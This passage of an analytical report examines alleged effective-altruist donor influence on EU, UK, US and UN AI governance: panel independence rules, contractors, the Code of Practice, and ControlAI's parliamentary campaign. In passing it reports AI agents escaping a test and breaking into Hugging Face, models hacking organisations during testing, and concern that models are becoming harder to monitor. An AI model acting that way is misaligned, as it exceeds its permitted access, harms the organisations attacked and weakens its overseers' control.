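Transformer disclosed that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. The article quoted the institute's Risto Uuk, who wanted the Office to hire more people faster. The institute still openly lobbies on enforcement and has sent the Commission its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

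Under the EU's staff rules, candidates must tell the Commission about any conflict of interest before it hires them, and officials must stay out of matters in which they have a personal interest. The Commission doesn't publish these declarations for ordinary staff, which is the main reason nobody can check Bertuzzi's "many". Once hired, officials draw their salaries from the EU budget, so the question is about their past jobs and present opinions. Outside advisers keep their other jobs, so it matters who is paying them now.

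### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed its main group of outside advisers, the Scientific Panel, on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's 60 experts serve for two years. They advise on which models pose systemic risk and how to test them, and they can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

The panel's powers are limited. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the support of 31 members, a majority. A member leading a piece of work can ask the Office to demand information from a company, but only with the backing of a third of the panel, and the Office may refuse. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and consults the chair when it assigns work, so the chair has some say over who examines what.

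Members must be independent of the AI industry. They can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. No equivalent rule covers ties to the industry's critics or to philanthropic funders, so someone whose salary comes from a charity that Jaan Tallinn funds counts as independent of Anthropic, although Tallinn was one of the company's first investors.

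The disclosure rules are broader. The form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) requires applicants to declare jobs, unpaid posts and research grants from the past five years, including money that went to their institution. This covers non-profit funders with an interest in the field, so a member whose laboratory had a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2023 should declare it. Applicants must also list shareholdings above €10,000, relevant interests of close relatives, and any position in which they "defended an opinion" on the subject.

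Declaring an interest doesn't disqualify anyone. Officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict, and if it does, they can reject an applicant or keep a member out of particular discussions and votes. The Commission publishes the declarations but asks search engines not to list them, so a reader has to know where to look. Even so, it discloses far more than the British government did about its taskforce's advisory board in 2023.

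### Ties of named people

The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Both have documented ties to the donors, though of different kinds.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's ties are mainly to research centres. He held a senior post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2013 to 2015, according to a CV on the institute's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* page. In 2014 he became executive director of CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. He no longer runs CSER, but CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* describes him as director of an AI governance programme that CSER runs jointly with another Cambridge centre. His work on catastrophic risk over about fifteen years is a better guide to his priorities than any grant.

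According to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*, Moës is executive director of The Future Society and was active in the drafting of the AI Act and the design of its enforcement. The Future Society is the ally that the Future of Life Institute helped to fund in 2023. Moës is an economist who previously worked at the Brussels think tank Bruegel. As a student, he did an internship on "the international governance of global risks" at a British institute that Bruegel's *Nicolas Moës* does not name.

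| Person | Role | Earlier tie | More recent tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Panel chair | Worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, then ran CSER | Directs a programme that CSER co-runs |
| Nicolas Moës | Panel vice-chair | None documented | Heads The Future Society, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute |
| Mantas Mazeika | Panel member | None documented | Works for the Center for AI Safety, which has had Open Philanthropy money |
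| Yoshua Bengio | Panel member | His institute, Mila, had an Open Philanthropy grant | Founded LawZero, a non-profit with several of the same donors |
| Jan Brauner | Safety unit official | Worked at RAND, which has had Open Philanthropy grants | None documented, and the EU pays his salary |

The Center for AI Safety announced Mazeika's appointment itself (CAIS, 2026). Bengio's LawZero, which aims to build safer AI systems, listed Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its first donors in 2025. These are present interests, unlike Ó hÉigeartaigh's Oxford job, because an organisation that needs its next grant has a reason to care what its funders think.

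Moës is the awkward case because he heads The Future Society, which campaigns for tough enforcement, and also helps to lead the panel that advises the enforcer. In November 2026 The Future Society and two other groups published an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the rules on advanced AI in full, up to fines and removal from the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised the letter and reported that Moës had met the EU's other advisory bodies as the panel's vice-chair. The rules allow him to hold both roles, but would not if his group were an AI company asking for leniency. No comment from Moës on the overlap was found.

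Even so, the panel is not an effective-altruist body. The Commission says most members are academics. Ten belong to ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, and the panel includes the ethicist Judith Simon and the law professor Michèle Finck. Five members, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, are present or former members of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. If those five and the other three panel members in the table all supported an alert, they would be 23 short of the majority needed.

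### Contractors and fellowships

Besides the panel's opinions, the Commission will have tools built by contractors to help officials judge how risky a model is. In late 2025 it awarded contracts to METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI for work connected with "loss of control" (The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026)).

METR began as ARC Evals, the testing group that had partnered with the British taskforce, and Epoch AI has received Open Philanthropy grants. METR's head, Beth Barnes, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that even a 1% chance of an AI takeover would be too great a risk to take to get AI's benefits sooner. These contracts may matter more than who chairs the panel, because officials can easily test what their tools measure and will struggle to test anything else. But METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, so a critic of industry influence could object to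 the same contract because of METR's ties to AI companies.

Fellowships are a slower route. AlgorithmWatch's example of a donor-funded fellow inside government comes from the US Senate. Brussels has had a smaller scheme since 2022, when Training for Good, a charity with roots in the effective altruism movement, started an EU Tech Policy Fellowship. It trained people for policy careers, placed some with think tanks, and continued as the Talos Fellowship. The scheme shows that the movement set out to supply Brussels with staff, but no count of its former fellows in the AI Office was found.

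### Where the list of risks came from

The December 2023 compromise required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these broadly to include large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, an introductory paragraph that explains the law without adding duties, gives examples.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 was meant to give companies the more practical guidance they needed. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they obey the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. Twenty-seven companies had signed by mid-September, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

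The Code lists four risks that signatories with the most powerful models must always assess. For any other risk, a company first works out whether its model poses that risk on a systemic scale.

| Risk | Does recital 110 name it? | Must signatories always assess it? | Is it in the Commission's July 2026 summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
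| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | As disinformation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | As a threat to fundamental rights |
| Harm to privacy | Yes | No | As a threat to fundamental rights |

Every catastrophic risk on the Code's short list is therefore also in the Act. Officials in the safety unit can't have put them there, because the unit didn't exist when the negotiators agreed the text. Much of the recital's wording follows a code of conduct that the G7 published in October 2023, which also covered bias and privacy.

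The Code's drafters, however, chose to keep the recital's risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control on the compulsory list and to leave out discrimination. Early drafts had included large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider, and the final version did not return it to the compulsory list. Chatham House records complaints that the drafting weakened protection for fundamental rights.

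Some of the drafters had donor ties. The Commission had chosen independent experts to lead the work. They included Bengio, who chaired one of the groups on risk, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee, who was a vice-chair of another group. Both men now sit on the Scientific Panel. But largely the same people led the early drafts, which had discrimination on the compulsory list, so their ties don't explain why it was removed. Between drafts, they received feedback, much of it from companies that wanted fewer duties. Campaigners had accused the AI Office of giving American companies privileged access to the process. Company pressure seems the likelier cause, though none of the drafters has said so publicly.

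### The digital-rights objection

AlgorithmWatch's position paper of September 2025 is the most developed criticism of the catastrophe agenda in Europe, but it doesn't examine the AI Office's staff. Müller and Spielkamp, who wrote it, say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how priorities are set. They argue that extinction looks like a neutral concern because everybody opposes it, so officials who put it first can avoid arguing about whose rights an AI system violates today.

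They add that people who calculate risks tend to prefer ones with a short, simple path to disaster. An AI that escapes and does damage is easy to model. They describe a longer path, in which human-rights violations weaken democracies, governments become unable to cooperate, and the world can't deal with an existential threat. They consider that path about as plausible and think longtermists neglect it, though they concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research. For a regulator, the worry is that a unit full of evaluators will look for harms it can produce in a test and miss those it can't, such as the erosion of a democracy.

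Defenders of the Office can point out that the law it has to enforce names loss of control and biological weapons. But the law also names discrimination, so it doesn't explain the Office's order of priorities. AlgorithmWatch noted in April 2026 that Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. It blamed the AI companies for the change and did not mention effective altruism.

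The other defence is about expertise. In the Office's first months, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a highly qualified AI scientist already. They held up Britain as a model for putting Bengio on an advisory board, and the United States for hiring Paul Christiano. The Citizens had criticised both men's appointments to the British board a year earlier. An essay in Tech Policy Press similarly urged the Commission to put choosing leading researchers and independent evaluators for the panel ahead of filling national quotas. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was "very small".

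This argument is convincing for people who can test whether a model helps to make a weapon, many of whom learned to do so at donor-funded groups because few others paid for that work before 2023. It is less convincing for other kinds of expertise, because Europe has plenty of specialists in discrimination and data protection, and the Commission decides how many of them it wants on the panel. The regulation that set up the panel listed "fundamental rights and equality" among the expertise to look for. Three months later, the Commission left that phrase out of the matching criterion in its call for applicants, explaining that it now needed experts on general-purpose models. A detailed list of eight fields further down in the call still included fundamental rights, as well as loss of control, self-replication and AI that improves itself.

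Digital-rights groups also have a voice through the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. In November 2026 the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs.

### The first months of enforcement

No fine under the new powers was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission's best-documented step was to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI.

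Events explain the questions well enough, although they look like the agenda Bertuzzi described. The questions came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and after Anthropic said that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. A regulator with no effective altruists on its staff would have sent much the same questions. Brando Benifei, who had co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face case from "a corporate blog post", and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

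The timetable is harder for the defenders to explain. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which protect people from the harms that digital-rights groups care about most, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules on large models took effect on schedule. An official who gave priority to catastrophic risks would have been content with that result, but it can be explained without donor influence. The heads of leading European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, and the Commission was under pressure to simplify its laws. The same package of amendments also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which is not a typical longtermist priority.

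### The Siemens chairman

In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has large interests in AI. On 10 June the campaign groups Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby asked the Commission to revoke the appointment.

Snabe also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). He had suspended his advisory roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, but the civil society groups argued that these roles might still influence him. Anyone can check these posts, and each is with a company that could gain from his advice.

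The complaint had not succeeded by 18 November, when Snabe presented his plans to the AI Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act. No public reply from Snabe or the Commission to the complaint was found.

The Commission may have accepted Snabe's industry ties, which it forbids on the Scientific Panel, because an envoy promotes the use of AI and doesn't enforce the law. Snabe would probably have failed the panel's independence test, since Siemens sells AI systems. The Commission applies its strictest rule on industry ties to 60 part-time advisers but was more lenient with a prominent envoy whose job includes shaping its industrial AI strategy. If officials are as lenient about effective-altruist ties as they were about Snabe's, critics have reason to ask for the safety unit's declarations. No comparable formal complaint about effective-altruist ties in the AI Office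 was found.

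## How has the allegation figured in British politics since the summit?

The allegation has figured less in British politics since the summit than one might expect. Since late 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, has persuaded more than 125 British lawmakers to sign a statement on the danger of extinction from AI. In September 2026 a Labour MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government declined to support it, but the AI minister cited copyright law and a shortage of data centres rather than the campaign's funding. The loudest attacks on the donors came from Washington. Byline Times, which had pursued the story in 2023, turned its attention to a panel at the United Nations.

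### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI had opposed voluntary scaling policies at the time of Bletchley, and then the proposed exemption for foundation models in Brussels. It says it began briefing British lawmakers in November 2024. Its staff write to politicians they have no connection with, offer to meet them to discuss extinction risk, and ask them to sign a public statement.

The four-sentence statement opens with a reference to the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The next two sentences contrast specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and economic growth, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". In the last, signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation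 for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is only asking ministers to honour it.

In an account of the group's first year or so, its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported more than 110 supporters by January 2026, two debates in the House of Lords and a staff of fewer than 15. By 5 May the group had 125 supporters, with 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Kamal Ahmed (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, so growth may have slowed.

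The campaign's supporters include Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds. They don't all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, told Kamal Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and also "serious and significant investment" in British AI. Someone repeating a donor's message would be unlikely to call for that investment.

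Little is publicly known about the funding. The Guardian named Tallinn as a backer in December 2025, but no figure for his support was found, and Miotti describes the budget as small without giving an amount. Britain's official lobbying register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not organisations that lobby for themselves, so there is no British equivalent of the spending figure that the Future of Life Institute declared in Brussels.

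The documented tie is therefore a grant from one donor, Tallinn, who does not appear to call himself an effective altruist. An effective ban on superintelligence would presumably lower the value of his Anthropic shares, if he still has them, so the theory that donors spread fear to enrich themselves fits this campaign badly.

### How the recruitment compares

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment of lawmakers with eight other British campaigns, using figures up to 5 May 2026. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns they had found in recent British political history, and recommended that donors give ControlAI more money.

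Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They disclosed this and said that ControlAI had commented on their draft. Their data on ControlAI came from its own reports, website and staff.

They picked eight well-known and fairly successful campaigns, and recorded how many people each had signed up, over what period and with how many staff. The table leaves out two of them. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors through an online form. The last two columns are calculated from the post's figures.

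| Campaign | Who signed | Period | Signatures a month | Signatures a year per parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 members | 16 months | 7.8 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 5.8 | 23 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 17 to 29 |
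| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 6 to 12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 | 8 to 33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 2 to 3 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 0.8 | 1 to 2 |

ControlAI does well here, but other campaigns have done as well or better. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gathered signatures faster, even when they are averaged over the whole campaign. The People's Pledge recruited MPs about two and a half times as fast as ControlAI, since only about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are MPs. Zero Hour did about as well per staff member, and possibly much better.

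lgonza and the co-author answer that the other campaigns had a head start. Parliament had already passed a climate law before Zero Hour existed, and Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. When ControlAI began, they write, only one sitting legislator anywhere, an American congressman, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. That is a reasonable point, although they overdo it when they rate the issue's novelty as "very high". A British prime minister had hosted a summit with a session on losing control of AI only a year earlier.

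They also treat signing ControlAI's statement as a bigger commitment than signing an Early Day Motion, the parliamentary petition that the Big Ask used. It is probably only a slightly bigger commitment for an MP whose party had promised the regulation in question.

About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings would have produced just under 80 signatures. The other 45 or more would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began, so some supporters may not have needed persuading. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but according to the post these led to only five to ten signatures.

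### From a statement to a ban

The campaign first tried to change a law on 18 March 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to the government's cyber security bill with the group's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. Ministers would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza's post came out, and no record of a later decision was found.

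Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Bills introduced this way seldom pass without the government's help.

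Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers, the former civil service head Robin Butler, and politicians as far apart as Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. ControlAI published the letter.

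The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was set for 13 November, but no record was found of what happened that day.

### Do signatures amount to influence?

ControlAI has clearly influenced what some backbenchers do. Before September it was inviting MPs to table its own draft bill, and the actor Stephen Fry had publicly urged them to take it up. Sobel, who had already used the group's advice on his amendment, then introduced a bill with the aim ControlAI had been campaigning for. The bill would very probably not have appeared that month without the campaign.

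About 46 MPs had signed the statement by May, roughly 7% of the Commons, and some were in opposition. The Big Ask, a climate campaign, had the support of 64% of MPs, and a climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after its launch. A government with a large majority can easily ignore 46 MPs when it sets policy, particularly if most of them have done nothing beyond signing the statement.

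ControlAI has also had far less contact with ministers than the companies it wants to restrain. Using government disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At DSIT, the department responsible for AI, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. The post acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. Even so, the counts suggest that the companies had the more privileged access to ministers in this period.

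Burnham's plan for the G20 is the best candidate for influence on the government. Within a month of the letter, he told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during Britain's presidency and develop a "new global code" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Both the timing and the forum are consistent with influence.

Burnham's speech matches the letter less well in content. The letter called for an agreement to deal with superintelligence as a security threat, whereas Burnham promised a code that would also "capture its benefits". He also had other reasons to take up the subject. That autumn there were reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning about extinction. A new prime minister with a G20 presidency coming up might well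 have chosen AI without a letter. A draft of the speech from before 11 September, or an account from somebody in Downing Street, would help to show whether the letter influenced him. ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, but it doesn't claim the G20 plan as its work.

### How opponents answered

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model. He therefore saw no reason to do "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

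John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed books risks an expensive lawsuit from the publishers, but this does not amount to a ban on training, and the developer can avoid the risk by paying for licences. The law also has little effect on training done outside Britain. When Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of its pictures, it dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

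Narayan's point about data centres is better, though it also counts against relying on any British law. If superintelligence can't be built in Britain, a ban there wouldn't stop anyone, and the danger comes from models that companies train in America or China. The 70 lawmakers seem to have understood this, since they asked for an international agreement as well as a law.

Others objected on economic grounds. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026), written for Labour readers, argued that a services economy dependent on American technology investment should not treat AI as something to resist. It warned that policies limiting AI development could make Britain's voice "irrelevant in DC and San Francisco". This argument concerns Britain's bargaining position and does not depend on who funded ControlAI's campaign.

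A search of British news coverage found no politician attacking ControlAI's donors. News coverage misses much of what MPs say in committees and late debates, so such attacks may exist, but they have not become a familiar part of the argument. A committee chair complained about outside interests that September, but she was objecting to Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic, not to a philanthropist.

This may be partly because the campaign's supporters are hard to caricature. They include Conservatives, Labour left-wingers and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. A politician who attacked the donors would imply that these supporters, many of them senior colleagues, had been fooled or bought. Companies that dislike the campaign also have little need to attack it in public while they meet ministers several times a week.

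### The American version

In the United States, officials do attack the donors by name. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and had mapped hundreds of organisations, tracing much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, four of the donors in the British allegation. Weiss-Blatt put their combined giving at more than $1 billion and called the result a "top down" movement, not a grassroots one.

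An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders in both parties recognised, and that much of its funding went to scientific progress. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that groups on the map shared a vocabulary but did not necessarily coordinate.

Weiss-Blatt's description fits ControlAI's work in Britain fairly well, because a handful of paid staff recruited most of the lawmakers. But it has little bearing on whether the lawmakers were right to sign, and ControlAI put its name to the statement, the draft bill and the letter. Sacks's evidence was weaker. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans, but the two countries differ in many ways besides one foundation's grants, including what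 their newspapers may print.

Adelstein replied to Sacks that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, not the extinction risk that donors were supposedly promoting. That was a good reply at the time, but it quickly became dated. By September 2026, a Politico poll cited by Forlini found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donor-funded campaigns may have contributed to that, but so did AI agents breaking into other people's computers that summer.

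The attacks intensified that month, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for AI development to slow down. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, called its ideology "dangerous". In October, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, went further. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use a network of campaign funds, charities and research groups to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

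Mathur (2026) opened *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, with a post in which an account linked to the Department of War said the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". But Mathur's own criticism drew on the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who group effective altruism with several other Silicon Valley philosophies. This criticism treats the movement and the technology companies as part of the same group, whereas Trump's officials set them against each other.

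No British or other European politician appears to have repeated the American version. Narayan has complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster, which sounds like Sacks, but people were already using the word about the Bletchley summit in 2023. The nearest European example is Cédric O's testimony to French deputies in May 2026, in which he blamed Elon Musk's letter and did not mention effective altruism. The American attacks depend on a quarrel between Trump's officials and people who want AI regulated. Burnham's government has no obvious reason to join in, since it presents itself as a leader on AI safety.

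### The UN panel

Byline Times, which had covered the subject before Bletchley, returned to it on 25 September 2026. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI, which is supposed to be independent, had close ties to donors who had financed the companies the panel was assessing. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation.

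Public records support the charge for at least one prominent member, Yoshua Bengio. He co-chairs the 40-member panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The first donors to his non-profit, LawZero, included Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which had given money to OpenAI. No reply from Bengio to the Byline Times report was found.

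The panel itself has other funders. It names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by eBay's founder. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* pointed out that the panel had not given the amounts or explained how it would manage the interests of donors and members. This is the more useful criticism. A few philanthropists have paid for so much research on this subject that a panel of 40 experts will almost certainly include some of their grantees, and the important question is whether those members step aside when they should.

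Four days before Ahmed's report, the panel had issued its first short paper, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the paper discussed the break-in mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. They thought that OpenAI had failed to supervise its own system and that the remedy was ordinary corporate liability.

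AI agents had just escaped from a test and attacked another company, so a panel without any donor-funded members could easily have picked the same case, even though a suspicious reader would expect a paper about loss of control from a panel with these ties. Without those members, the panel might have put more of the blame on OpenAI. To show that the donors' money made that difference, someone would need the panel's drafts or an account from a member who was overruled.

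### Ministers and parties in late 2026

Burnham has moved closer to the campaign's language than to its policy. On 4 December, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported his warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. The AI minister, Narayan, now attends cabinet. But PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported in October that he wants what he calls a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Sunak's government took a similar position in 2023, when it talked about extinction, convened other countries and put off legislation.

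*Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), published by spiked on 3 December, attacked Burnham's warning. (An NPC is a background character in a video game who repeats a script.) Its writer, Andrew Orlowski, had attacked effective altruism by name in 2023. This time he attacked the prime minister for wanting to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn't exist".

For now the dispute over a ban is mainly between ministers and backbenchers rather than between parties. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians all signed the September letter, and the minister who turned down the bill belongs to the same party as the MP who wrote it.
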